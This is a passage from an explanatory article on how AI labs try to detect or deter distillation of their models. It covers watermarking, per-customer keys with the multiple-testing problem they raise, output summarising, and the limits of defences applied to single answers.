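Both tests work only if the lab marked its text in advance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* found that training on a model's unmarked text is difficult to detect in the most realistic situations. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude, which some people cite as a sign of distillation. Lambert explains that a model picks up such phrases when it learns to predict the next token of Claude's text. But that text could also have come from the web. Neither this sign nor the test that found traces of an older Claude model in Kimi K3 appears to have a published rate of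 false accusations.

A reliable watermark can identify the text but doesn't show how the developer got it. A student model could pick up the same mark from a lab's customer, a reseller's records or articles that people wrote with the model's help. A lab could narrow this down by giving each customer a different key. If it then tested a suspect model against 1,000 keys at the 5% level, about 50 would match by chance, so it would again need a much stricter threshold. A match would point to the customer whose answers the student had learned from, which could help the lab in a contract dispute, but it wouldn't show whether the customer had passed the answers on deliberately.

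### What the labs use and how real copying differs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use summaries, and Anthropic also rewrites connector text. No lab is known to use antidistillation sampling or DOGe, although Google hasn't explained how it degrades student models. Google introduced the SynthID watermark in its Gemini chatbot in 2024 but doesn't appear to have used it to accuse anyone of distillation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a watermark for this purpose.

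Real copiers also train on more mixed data than the student models in these experiments. A student usually learns from one teacher, and all of its new training text is altered or marked. A large Chinese developer combines answers from several US models with its own data, as Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly have. This mixing would weaken each lab's watermark and might dilute the harm from altered text, but it would also make it harder for the developer to work out which source had damaged its model.

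Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to single answers can work, because a researcher and someone copying the model may ask for the same proof and both need all of its steps. They favour looking for patterns across many requests, but they think existing systems that do this mostly detect distillation after it has happened. If a customer uses one account under its own name, the lab can easily find the related requests, but they may look the same whether or not the customer trains a model on the answers.
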